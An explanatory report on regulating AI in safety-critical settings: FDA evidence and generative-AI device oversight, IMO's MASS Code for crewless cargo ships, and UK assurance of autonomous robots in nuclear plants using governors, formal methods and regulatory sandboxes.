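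Among the 819 participants whose results could be fully analysed, sensitivity was 87.2% (confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7%. The true sensitivity may therefore be somewhat below the target. The software could grade the images of 96.1% of patients. The trial was prospective and tested the whole procedure, including the people who used the camera, but it measured agreement with experts and did not follow patients to see whether screening saved their sight.

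### What evidence supports the devices already on the market

Few AI devices have evidence of even this quality. The number of FDA-authorised AI devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 of these devices and found clinical performance studies for 505. Only 41 of these studies were prospective, and only 12 were randomised.

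*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. The summaries for 77 of them included the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and only 26 included race or ethnicity. Both studies relied on what manufacturers and the FDA published. The confidential applications may contain more, but a hospital can use only the public information to judge whether a device will suit its patients.

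Change plans were also uncommon. Only 28 of the 168 devices had one, and more than half of those were in radiology, where images are plentiful and a maker can often test a new model on stored data.

Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, which suggests that better testing might have caught some of the faults, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The count also misses unreported errors, and an American recall can be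 as minor as a software correction.

The strongest kind of evidence comes from randomised trials that follow patients afterwards. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of one such trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, software scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

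Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. They are a good test because they include cancers that the screening missed, and detecting more harmless tumours doesn't improve the figure. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence that AI screening is at least about as safe as screening without it than that it prevents interval cancers. In interim results, AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

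Even this evidence applies less well once the product changes. The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its final results came only after enough time had passed for interval cancers to appear, so they describe software that was several years old. A maker could retrain the model in weeks and show on stored mammograms that the new version was no less accurate, which would be a reasonable basis for a modest update. But that test would not show whether radiologists work as well with the new version or whether women benefit as much. Those conclusions would still be inferences from the older trial.

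### Devices built on language models

A model that reads X-rays gives one of a few possible answers, which a tester can mark as right or wrong, whereas a language model can answer the same question in many ways. If it gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 answers to a particular question, a tester would have to ask that question about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, and patients will ask many different questions.

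In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, so makers still have to use the ordinary routes to market. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA is considering judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, ranging from giving information, through directing a clinician's actions and acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that summarises a patient's notes would rank low on the first scale, and software that changed a drug dose by itself would rank at the top. The FDA also suggests stronger controls for products that patients use directly, because patients are less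 able to recognise errors (*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The FDA bases its approach to testing partly on how doctors qualify. The software would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running the software alongside doctors without letting it affect care, or by using actors trained to play patients. Lenz objects that this is largely verification and validation under new names. A more serious criticism is that the FDA does not explain how makers should write requirements for software whose outputs vary, even though the pass marks have to come from those requirements.

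The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated tests and reviews of sampled outputs by clinicians. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them. The reluctance is understandable, because if software wrongly tells a patient that chest pain is harmless, the maker may never learn what happened to the patient.

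More than 500 comments had arrived by November, offering competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not legally count as a device. That boundary matters because a general chatbot may answer medical questions even if its maker never presents it as a medical product.

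Change plans are harder to write for devices that use language models, because many makers build on a model that another company trains and updates. They may not know what will change or be able to test the old version against the new one. The FDA has asked about using device master files, in which a supplier gives the agency confidential information that device makers can refer to without seeing it. This could help the FDA assess the underlying model, but the device maker would still need notice of each update and enough time to test it. If the supplier withdrew the old version before the maker finished testing, the maker would have to either release an untested device or switch it off.

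## How does the new shipping code regulate a ship with nobody aboard?

A cargo ship with nobody aboard must be able to reach a safe condition by itself, because the nearest person who could help may be hours away. Under the MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, the company seeking approval defines in advance the ship's limits and what the ship will do if it exceeds them.

### What the Code covers

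The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. Its provisions set out what ships and companies "should" do, and governments decide whether to apply them. It covers cargo ships under the main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which means ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

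SOLAS remains binding, and the Code supplements it where the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) judges that complying with the existing rules is impracticable or insufficient. The flag state then records any exemptions on the ship's ordinary certificates. The Code applies to each function separately, so a fully crewed ship may need approval only for its autonomous navigation.

The chapters on particular functions are goal-based. For example, after a fire in any single compartment directly linked to control of the ship, the ship should stay under control or enter a fallback state.

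### Limits inside limits

Suppose a company wants to run a 120-metre container ship between two ports with nobody aboard. The ship is invented, but the terms are the Code's:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Describes the ship, its functions and who or what controls them | The ship navigates itself in open water; a remote operator brings it into port |
| Operational envelope | The capabilities and limits of the whole ship | Waves up to three metres; at most ten ships within six nautical miles; a working link to shore |
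| Operational design domain | The conditions in which one system works as intended | Collision avoidance with two working radars |
| Degraded state | A system has left its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | One radar has failed; the ship continues at 8 knots in clear weather |
| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its envelope | The ship holds position in a waiting area |
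| Contingency plan | Actions for when the fallback state is not enough | The company calls a tug and warns nearby ships |

The envelope should include every degraded state that the company could reasonably foresee. One clause uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance, which the Code elsewhere calls a degraded state. Whether the voyage may continue depends on which term applies, so the binding version needs to resolve the inconsistency.

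### A failed radar, then a lost link

When the ship's first radar fails, the collision-avoidance system should detect that it has left its design domain, and the remote operator and the master should receive an alert. If the risk assessment showed that the ship could sail safely on one radar at 8 knots in clear weather, the ship slows down and continues. If fog then closes in, the ship leaves its envelope, even though no other equipment has failed.

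The weather stays clear, but the satellite terminal fails. The Code calls for the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, so a second link takes over. When the second link also fails, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and must enter a fallback state.

The Code does not specify how long the ship should wait for the link to return. At 8 knots the ship covers about 2.5 kilometres in ten minutes, so it could enter much busier water while waiting. The company has to choose the waiting time and justify it.

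The company must also choose the fallback state. Stopping at once could leave the ship in the middle of a shipping lane, so the company might instead program it to leave the lane and hold position in a waiting area. But on the way there, the ship has to avoid other traffic with a collision-avoidance system that has already lost a radar. The Code therefore calls for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need. The second could be anchoring, if the water is shallow enough, and the anchor should work without a crew.

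The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but in this case it cannot because it has no link. The operators know only that the connection has failed, and must work out from the approved plan what the ship is probably doing. If the ship's engine then fails and it starts to drift, the company activates its contingency plan.

### Approval in five steps

The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, approves the ship. The process has five steps, which may overlap:

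1. **Preliminary design.** The company submits its concept of operations, an outline design and a high-level risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary approval.** It adds a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and machines, a list of departures from existing rules and a plan for verification and validation.
3. **Testing.** It tests individual systems and then the whole ship. Simulation can help, but should not replace full-scale tests.
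4. **Final approval.** It submits the test reports and explains why the design is equivalent to what the rules normally demand. It also proposes what later surveys should inspect.
5. **Operation.** It keeps to the conditions of approval and repeats the relevant parts of the risk assessment when a change alters the concept of operations.

The Code's standard throughout is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". It doesn't express this level as a number, whereas SORA starts from a tolerable death rate. The company and the flag state agree on the criteria for each ship, which suits a technology with few precedents. But two flag states could accept quite different evidence for the same design, and shipowners can often choose their flag.

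A company cannot complete full-scale tests without putting the ship to sea, so the flag state may issue a provisional certificate during the third step. Before it does, the flag state should confirm that the individual systems have passed their tests, approve the updated design documents and, if simulations were used, accept their results. The certificate limits the trial to a stated area and period. The Code also calls for extra protection during trials, such as a different mode of operation from the final design, so our container ship might carry a crew at first.

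Before the Code was adopted, some delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The adopted text gives the task to the "Administration", which under SOLAS means the flag state. But the adopting resolution leaves other governments free to require extra safety measures in their own waters, so a provisional certificate does not guarantee that a coastal state will allow the trial.

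### Certificates for the control room

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate from the flag state of each ship it operates, according to DNV's summary, *IMO MSC 111* (2026). DNV is a Norwegian classification society, an organisation that sets technical rules for ships and often inspects them on behalf of governments. A centre that runs ten ships under four flags would need ten certificates from four governments and ten documents setting minimum staffing. Each government would also have to approve the centre's overall plan for sharing out watches.

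This arrangement gives each flag state a say in how the centre controls its ships, but it divides oversight of the centre among them. If a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the flag state that issued it should review the other certificates it has issued to that centre. The clause does not cover certificates from other flag states, even if the same faulty software controls their ships.

### When a change needs a new survey

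Inspectors survey the ship and the centre every year. They should also carry out an additional survey after a major repair or modification, which may include:

- a software update that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of any system;
- a change to the concept of operations;
- a repair after a serious failure;
- for the ship, any change to its list of remote operations centres.

Adding a second ship to a centre may also prompt a review, because the flag state may have approved the staffing for one.

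The rule on software is poorly suited to retrained models. If the maker retrains the container ship's camera system to recognise fishing boats better, the new version might be compatible, secure and stable, yet worse at recognising buoys. A careful flag state could still order a survey, because the list of changes is not exhaustive and the company should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change. But the Code has no equivalent of the FDA's change plans.

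An inspector may also have trouble telling which software version is approved. *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), a submission from the International Association of Classification Societies, proposed that the records attached to the certificates state the certified software version and when a new version needs another survey. The adopted forms have no field for either. They list the key systems and the date of any major modification, but an inspector who finds version 4.2 running would have to look elsewhere to learn whether it was approved.

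### A master in every mode

The ship should have exactly one human master at any time, whatever its mode of operation. The master may work from the shore centre. Different masters may take charge during one voyage if each has enough time to become familiar with the situation before accepting responsibility. The navigation system should not use or alter a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

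The Code does not limit how many ships one master may command. It calls for staffing that allows for fatigue and emergencies, but the flag state decides the numbers. Under the Code, onboard crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions, with "ample time" to understand the situation. It is doubtful that people ashore can do this in practice.

A lost link also leaves the master responsible for a ship that no person can control, even though the master should have the means to intervene when necessary. During the fallback, safety depends on what the master and designers decided earlier. Keeping a human master still makes it clear who must approve the plan, respond to alerts and answer to investigators.

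Binding treaties already require masters to help people in distress, and the Code tries to make this possible for a master ashore. The ship should carry rescue equipment that people can use without a crew's help, space for them and a way for them to talk to the shore centre. But another provision places the master physically on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, it would require the master to be on the ship as soon as a rescued person came aboard. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and an exception for rescued people would fix it.

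### What the ship must record

After an accident on a ship with nobody aboard, investigators will depend heavily on its logs. Under the Code, the logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation completely, including remote operation and automated decisions. The company should keep the data for at least 30 days, protect data stored on board from damage in an accident, and give the data to the flag state or accident investigators on request. The existing SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's version of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

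An earlier draft listed the time of each degraded state and fallback response among the items to record. Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), proposed deleting that item because they thought the general logging rules covered it. The adopted text omits it. A complete record should still contain these events, but listing them explicitly would have made it easier to compare ships and count how often each one went outside its limits.

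The same submission suggested giving port and coastal states access to the logs, but the adopted text does not. If the container ship nearly hits a ferry off a foreign coast, the coastal state may have to ask the flag state or an investigating authority for the data. It would need to ask quickly, because the company may delete the data after 30 days.

### Principles without tests

The software chapter is less than two pages long and sets out eight principles. Three of them are especially difficult to apply to a learned component:

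| Principle | What the Code says | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Software should be explainable throughout its life and for all decision-making processes | Who needs which explanation, and how to check that it is accurate |
| Robustness | Software should perform consistently in a variety of circumstances, and developers should test this | Which circumstances, and how much performance may fall |
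| Freedom from bias | Developers should prevent unintended bias | A definition of bias and a way to measure it |

The Code gives no test or pass mark for any of them. It suggests that companies may use software quality standards and lists several, including IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Such standards can help an inspector check that engineers developed and tested the software in an orderly way. But the chapter does not mention machine learning and has nothing like EASA's learning assurance.

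The code covers bias in a single sentence. At sea, bias might mean that a camera system trained mostly on large steel ships often misses small wooden boats. An engineer could measure the miss rate for each type of vessel, but would still need to know which types to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. The code's demand for explainability is so broad that a strict reading could rule out many neural networks, whereas EASA asks for much less.

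IMO left the details open because a fixed test for today's camera systems might be useless for the next generation, and because the Code has to cover very different ships. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published in October 2026 by IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, Liam Talbot calls the goal-based approach sensible for these reasons. But he asks how a ship can detect that it is nearing the limits of its design domain, and what evidence would show that its fallback is safe. If every company, classification society and regulator answers such questions separately, the industry may adopt incompatible methods. Talbot proposes a common engineering interpretation that traces each requirement to the evidence for it and to the people who provide and accept that evidence.

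### Legal and practical objections

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from an advanced draft that the Code contradicts itself because it defines autonomous equipment as working without human intervention but requires human oversight and minimum staffing. The adopted text largely resolves the staffing objection by letting remote operators fill the required posts. The oversight requirement conflicts only mildly with the definition, since software can choose a course by itself while a person remains able to overrule it. But the Code leaves little room for a ship that no human supervises.

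Friedman's other objections concern the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets ships pass through another country's territorial waters if their passage is "innocent". An autonomous ship's passage might not qualify if its sensors gather sensitive information or interfere with communications. However, the convention prohibits acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering, so ordinary navigation cameras would probably not count. A coastal state could still be suspicious of a foreign ship that continuously films its harbour and sends the pictures abroad.

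The convention also defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea, and Friedman asks whether a spill caused by software would qualify. It probably would, because the definition covers indirect introduction and people chose to send the ship out. Friedman also notes that states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels.

Governments raised more practical concerns when they adopted the Code. One wanted more attention to liability, possibly including strict liability for highly autonomous ships, under which the owner would pay without proof of fault. The Code makes the master responsible for safe operation but has no rule on who pays for an accident, and IMO's Legal Committee has a separate work programme on autonomous ships. Another concern was that the Code pays too little attention to the capacity and governance of communication networks. This omission is serious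 for the container ship, because its envelope depends on a link that its owner may not control.

The Cook Islands asked how seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, would find other work. The Code does not address this, and a technical safety code is perhaps the wrong place to do so. Other delegates pointed out that many developing countries lack the expertise to oversee these ships. This directly affects safety, because much of the Code depends on the flag state's judgement.

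### Japan's ships still have crews

Japan has its own inspection system for autonomous ships. Its transport ministry set up a study group on safety standards and inspection methods in 2024 and released the results in June 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Licenses Its First Autonomous Navigation Ro-Pax Ferry*. The ministry inspects each ship twice. The first inspection covers the design. After it, the ship counts as an "initial-stage autonomous ship", and people must take part in every task the navigation system performs. After the second inspection, the crew may use the system without its developers present, according to the shipping company NYK (2026).

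Japan's system is simpler than the Code's process and removes people more cautiously. The second certificate lets the developers leave the ship, but the crew stays. It also covers passenger ships, which the Code excludes. The first to qualify was a ferry, the *Olympia Dream Seto*, on 5 December 2025.

Three cargo ships followed by late March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026), which runs the development programme. One of them, the *Genbu*, is a 135-metre container ship designed with crewless operation in mind. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that it docked and undocked automatically at a difficult pier in Tokyo on 27 March. During the demonstration, one shore centre supported both the *Genbu* and the ferry.

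The foundation compares the ferry's system to level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, at which a car needs no human driver within its operating limits (The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025)). But the ferry's operator planned to use the system more as the crew became familiar with it, so a certificate for autonomous navigation is a poor guide to how much of each voyage the ship navigates itself.

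The Japanese ships are good evidence that autonomous navigation can work in commercial service, including in port, but much weaker evidence about a ship with nobody aboard. If a radar fails on the *Genbu*, someone can look out of the window, restart the equipment or steer by hand. The record would be more informative if operators published how often crews took over and whether the ship would have reached a safe state without them. IMO (2026) says that trials of crewless and remotely operated ships are increasing, but that few such ships exist so far.

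### Learning before the rules become binding

IMO intends to use an experience-building phase to improve the Code before making it binding. Governments and companies would report how they applied the Code and what happened, and IMO would analyse the reports. The committee agreed to this phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to design it, so IMO had no agreed reporting form when the Code took effect in July.

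The committee planned to return to the matter at its next meeting, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, it had not yet agreed on a framework. Under its draft instructions, the working group would design the phase, a reporting template and a data repository, and prepare detailed requests for the other IMO bodies that will review the Code.

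The schedule is tight even if the group finishes all this in December. IMO expects to begin developing the binding version in 2028, after perhaps a year of data collection, and to adopt it by July 2030. Several delegations called the plan unrealistic and suggested that the binding Code take effect in 2036 instead of 2032. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target, which it can revisit.

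DNV notes that IMO can adopt the binding Code before completing the experience-building phase. Slow reporting therefore cannot delay the rules indefinitely, but IMO could also make the provisions on fallback states binding before many ships have had to enter a fallback state without a crew.

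## How are autonomous robots justified in nuclear plants and other dangerous places?

A robot in a nuclear plant can be worth using even if it sometimes fails, because the alternative may be to send a person into radiation. British law lets the plant's operator count the avoided exposure as a benefit. The operator must still show that the robot's failures would do little harm, usually by surrounding its less predictable parts with simpler ones that can stop the robot.

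### What is reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner. A company may leave out a precaution only if its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Nuclear operators argue in their safety cases that they meet this test.

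Suppose two workers enter a store of radioactive waste ten times a year to look for corroded drums, and each receives a dose of one millisievert per visit. Each worker then receives 10 millisieverts a year, half the normal legal limit of 20, and their combined dose is 20 millisieverts. At the usual estimate of roughly a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, that is 0.001 expected deaths a year.

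A robot that made all ten inspections would spare workers that radiation exposure. But if it got stuck four times a year, and two workers each received 2.5 millisieverts per rescue, it would not reduce their total exposure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a British consultancy's research report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), considers both the risk a robot removes and the risk of recovering from its failures. If recovery is far more dangerous than the original task, the operator would probably need more confidence in the AI than anyone can currently justify.

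The operator must also consider other ways to keep people out of the hazardous area. If a remotely driven robot already inspects the drums, making it autonomous does not reduce anyone's radiation exposure, so the operator has to find another benefit, such as fewer collisions caused by tired drivers. Keeping the AI's outputs within safe limits is not enough to justify using it because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator could also stay within them.

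The government, regulators and industry have jointly written nine principles to guide the use of ALARP, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*. The principles are guidance and leave the legal duty in place.

### Seven recommendations

In 2021, researchers at the University of Manchester and Maynooth University wrote a white paper on robots in hazardous environments with three members of ONR's staff. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, offer voluntary advice that supplements existing standards. They make seven main recommendations:

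1. Assure the hardware as well as the software. Radiation can damage insulation, lubricants and electronics.
2. Include ethical hazards in the hazard assessment. For example, a robot's cameras should not become a means of watching the staff.
3. Combine several methods of verification and validation, and use the strongest on the parts that matter most to safety.
4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible. Where this is difficult, put a more analysable "governor" between the component and the rest of the system.
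5. Define the robot's tasks and missions clearly, including how each task might fail.
6. Continue checking the robot while it works, because the designers may have made wrong assumptions about its surroundings.
7. Trace each requirement through design and development into the finished system.

The paper advises developers to use opaque trained components only where necessary, and to avoid letting a system learn in operation unless absolutely necessary. It also suggests introducing autonomy gradually, starting with a remotely controlled robot, then letting software recommend actions to the operator, and only later letting the software carry them out.

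### Keeping a trained component away from the wheels

The governor is an independent safety monitor. A robot might, for example, drive between rows of waste drums and photograph them. A neural network labels the floor ahead as clear or blocked, and a route planner made of hand-written rules uses the labels to choose a path. If the planner controlled the motors directly, one wrong label could send the robot into a drum. The white paper advises against connecting a trained classifier directly to anything that moves, so the developer puts a governor between the planner and the motors.

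The governor receives the distance to the nearest object from a laser scanner, the robot's speed from wheel sensors, and its position on a map. It does not use the camera. The robot travels at up to 0.5 metres per second and can slow by 0.5 metres per second every second. If the governor takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and another 0.25 metres while braking. The developer adds 0.15 metres for measurement errors. At top speed, the governor therefore stops the robot when the laser detects anything within half a metre ahead, even if the network has labelled the floor clear. It can use the same distance to keep the robot away from walls and forbidden areas on the map.

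A program this simple may be short enough for engineers to examine every line. It should preferably run on a separate computer, so that one hardware fault cannot disable both the network and the governor. The two may still share a battery or a position sensor, and the hazard analysis has to cover failures of those shared parts.

Stopping is a good fallback for a slow robot on a level floor, but only for a while. If the robot stops where the radiation is intense, its electronics may fail before anyone can retrieve it. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore want developers to keep remote control as a backup and to show that they could recover the robot even if all its systems failed. Developers who use remote control by radio then also need a separate safety argument for the radio link.

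The governor prevents collisions, but it cannot detect a poor inspection. If a second neural network searches the photographs for corrosion and misses a leaking drum, the inspection has failed even if the robot drove perfectly. The operator needs a separate check on the inspection, such as a person who reviews the photographs.

### Stronger checks for the more important parts

The white paper's third recommendation lets the developer concentrate effort. Proving every part of the robot correct would be impossible, and most parts do not need it. For the drum inspector, the division might be as follows:

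| Part | What a failure could do | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, laser scanner and brakes | Let the robot hit a drum | Mathematical proof of the program; braking tests on the real floor |
| Route planner | Send the robot where it could become trapped | Automatic check of every state in a model; simulation |
| Network that labels the floor | Cause needless stops, if the governor works | Error rates on test pictures; small changes to the pictures |
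| Network that looks for corrosion | Leave a leaking drum in the store | Tests on corroded drums; human review of photographs |
| Program that files the photographs | Lose an inspection record | Ordinary software tests |

The governor lets the developer accept weaker evidence about the floor network. This only works if the governor can stop the robot in time, so the developer uses the strongest methods to check that it can. The developer can't accept weaker evidence about the corrosion network, because nothing else in the robot can catch its mistakes.

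### Proof, simulation and physical tests

Formal methods use mathematics and logic to prove that a program or design has a stated property. One of them, model checking, is a largely automatic search through every possible state of a formal model. Suppose the route planner distinguishes 20 locations, three battery levels, five tasks, whether the radio link works and whether the path is blocked. A model checker can search all 1,200 combinations and establish that the planner never starts a new inspection with a low battery. A person testing the real robot would be unlikely to try them all. More detailed models can have too many states for a computer to search.

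A proof applies to the model, which may differ from the real robot. The proof about the governor assumes, for instance, that the brakes slow the robot by 0.5 metres per second every second. Simulation lets the developer try thousands of drum arrangements and look for rare combinations that cause trouble, but the simulated floor may also be too simple. Physical tests use the real robot and floor but are slow and can cover only a few cases.

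The white paper recommends using the three methods to check one another. Suppose the physical tests show that the robot brakes only half as hard on a wet floor. It then needs 0.6 metres to stop, so the half-metre limit is too short. The developer must increase the limit or reduce the top speed, then repeat the proof and the simulations with the new braking figure. Without the physical tests, the proof would have been logically correct but based on the wrong braking figure for a wet floor.

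Even a crude simulation can be useful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study of one robot in which researchers used a simple simulation to reproduce 32 of 33 bugs from a field test. However, the researchers already knew about these bugs, and reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering a new one.

All three methods will miss some wrong assumptions, so the checks continue while the robots are in use. Each time the drum-inspection robot stops, the governor could compare the actual braking with the assumed figure and lower the robot's top speed if the floor has become slippery.

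### How three regulators sort uses of AI

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper explicitly sets no requirements and gives no guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the other two may still reject it.

The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. The examples for regions 1 and 2 below are invented.

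| Region | Consequence of failure | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Lower | AI suggests the order for routine drum inspections |
| 2 | Little or none | Higher | A robot drives itself round the store behind a governor |
| 3 | Significant | Lower | AI helps engineers design or maintain a safety system |
| 4 | Significant | Higher | AI optimises the control or protection of a plant |

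Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether people can check the AI's output before the plant acts on it. An engineer can spend a week checking a proposed maintenance schedule, but nobody can check each adjustment to a fast control system. In region 4, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage when the AI fails. One robot can fall into more than one region. The drum-inspection robot's driving might belong in region 2, while its search for corrosion belongs in region 3 if a missed leak would be serious.

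The lower regions still need a hazard analysis, because AI can affect a reactor's protection systems without being connected to them. In the regulators' example, AI analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown may also shut down the reactor, so the protection systems have to act more often than they should.

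The three regulators recommend using the simplest suitable technology. They acknowledge that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems. Confidence therefore has to come mainly from the surrounding design, such as independent layers of protection and conventional systems that limit the AI's inputs and outputs.

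The regulators also weigh the risks a robot creates against those it removes. A glove box is a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If a robot does the work, the risk that its AI will damage the container may be negligible compared with the radiation risk that workers avoid. The regulators advise designers to plan how to recover from failures here too.

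Experience with more important uses is scarce. ONR reported in its 2024 paper on regulating AI that no civil nuclear site in Britain had yet used AI for a critical safety or security function.

### What the sandboxes tested

ONR and the Environment Agency piloted a regulatory sandbox in 2023, in which companies and regulators discussed how to assure two possible uses of AI. According to ONR, Adelard wrote parts of a mock safety, security and environmental case for the sandbox. The regulators found little established good practice to use as a benchmark, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

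ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports the results of a second sandbox, which ended in March 2026. Four nuclear companies supplied the applications, some for reading X-ray images of welds and others for sorting or measuring radioactive waste. All the applications used components that were trained on labelled examples and then left unchanged.

In the first group, one AI component would look for defects in the X-ray images, and another would decide which needed action. A radiographer would then review every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the others. The target was the current industry standard of a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, with 95% confidence. A developer could show that the system met this target by testing it on 29 independent, representative defects, provided it missed none.

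A system that only just met the target would miss 10 of every 100 actionable defects. A radiographer who checked one in 20 of the images it cleared would find, on average, only 5% of those missed defects. Human radiographers also miss defects, so the AI might be no worse, but it could make the same mistake on every similar weld. Defects are rare in well-made welds, so developers may have too few real examples for training and may need artificial ones.

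One of the waste applications would use AI to find particular items in mixed waste, and a conventional gamma detector would then verify their radioactivity. The AI's detection performance was about 80%, whereas the existing manual process had put no items in the wrong category. The gamma detector is a valuable independent check, but if it scans only the items the AI picks out, it cannot catch those the AI overlooks.

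Another application would film drops of radioactive sludge, estimate how runny the sludge was and advise an operator how far to fill a container. Its initial target was to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. That would be too low for a system that acted alone, but a qualified person makes the final decision.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said that this was not a formal regulatory position and that safety would depend on the detailed designs. The participants mainly discussed mock assurance cases in workshops, which tested whether someone could construct a credible argument, not whether a finished machine was safe. The project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, which is another reason to be cautious about its optimistic conclusions.

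The discussions did produce practical advice. Operators can start with strict controls, measure how often the AI makes each kind of mistake, and relax the controls if the results justify it. They will also need enough expertise to question their suppliers, since legal responsibility stays with the operator. Suppliers may be reluctant to reveal their training data, so contracts need to deal with this early.

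ONR considers Britain's goal-based rules well suited to AI. An earlier report for ONR, from 2021, also found the regulator's safety principles strong, but concluded that the associated guidance needed interpretation before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI.

### What a monitor can miss

Simple monitors cannot recognise many of the hazards that make a trained AI component attractive. A laser scanner mounted at ankle height, for example, cannot detect a hole in the floor, a pipe at the height of the robot's camera, or a puddle of contaminated water that the wheels would spread through the building. Adelard explains that this limitation is hard to avoid because, if a conventional program could work out the right answer every time, the plant would use that program instead of the AI.

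Defenders of monitors reply that a governor only has to keep the robot within limits that engineers know to be safe, even if it cannot work out the right answer. This is persuasive for collisions, because half a metre of clearance is enough whether the object ahead is a drum or a ladder. For the puddle, the operator would have to add a suitable sensor or change the surroundings, perhaps by draining the floor or fencing off the area. Adelard likewise suggests adding lights when a camera system works poorly in the dark, or confining a robot to a space where it cannot cause serious harm.

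Tighter limits make the robot less useful. In the waste store, the robot would no longer reduce radiation dose at all if its governor stopped it needlessly four times a year in places where remote control could not free it. The developer therefore has to treat false alarms as a safety problem, even though each one leaves the robot in its fallback state.

Another trained component could monitor the first and might recognise subtler hazards. But a network trained to detect unfamiliar pictures depends on its own training data, so it may fail in the same conditions as the component it monitors, which would make it less useful. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors for now. It also warns against treating a network's confidence score as a probability, so a score of 99% does not mean that the network is wrong once in 100 cases. A simpler model that people can read, such as a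 decision tree, could veto the network's decisions. Its vetoes would be easier to examine, but it would still need measurements that reveal the hazard.

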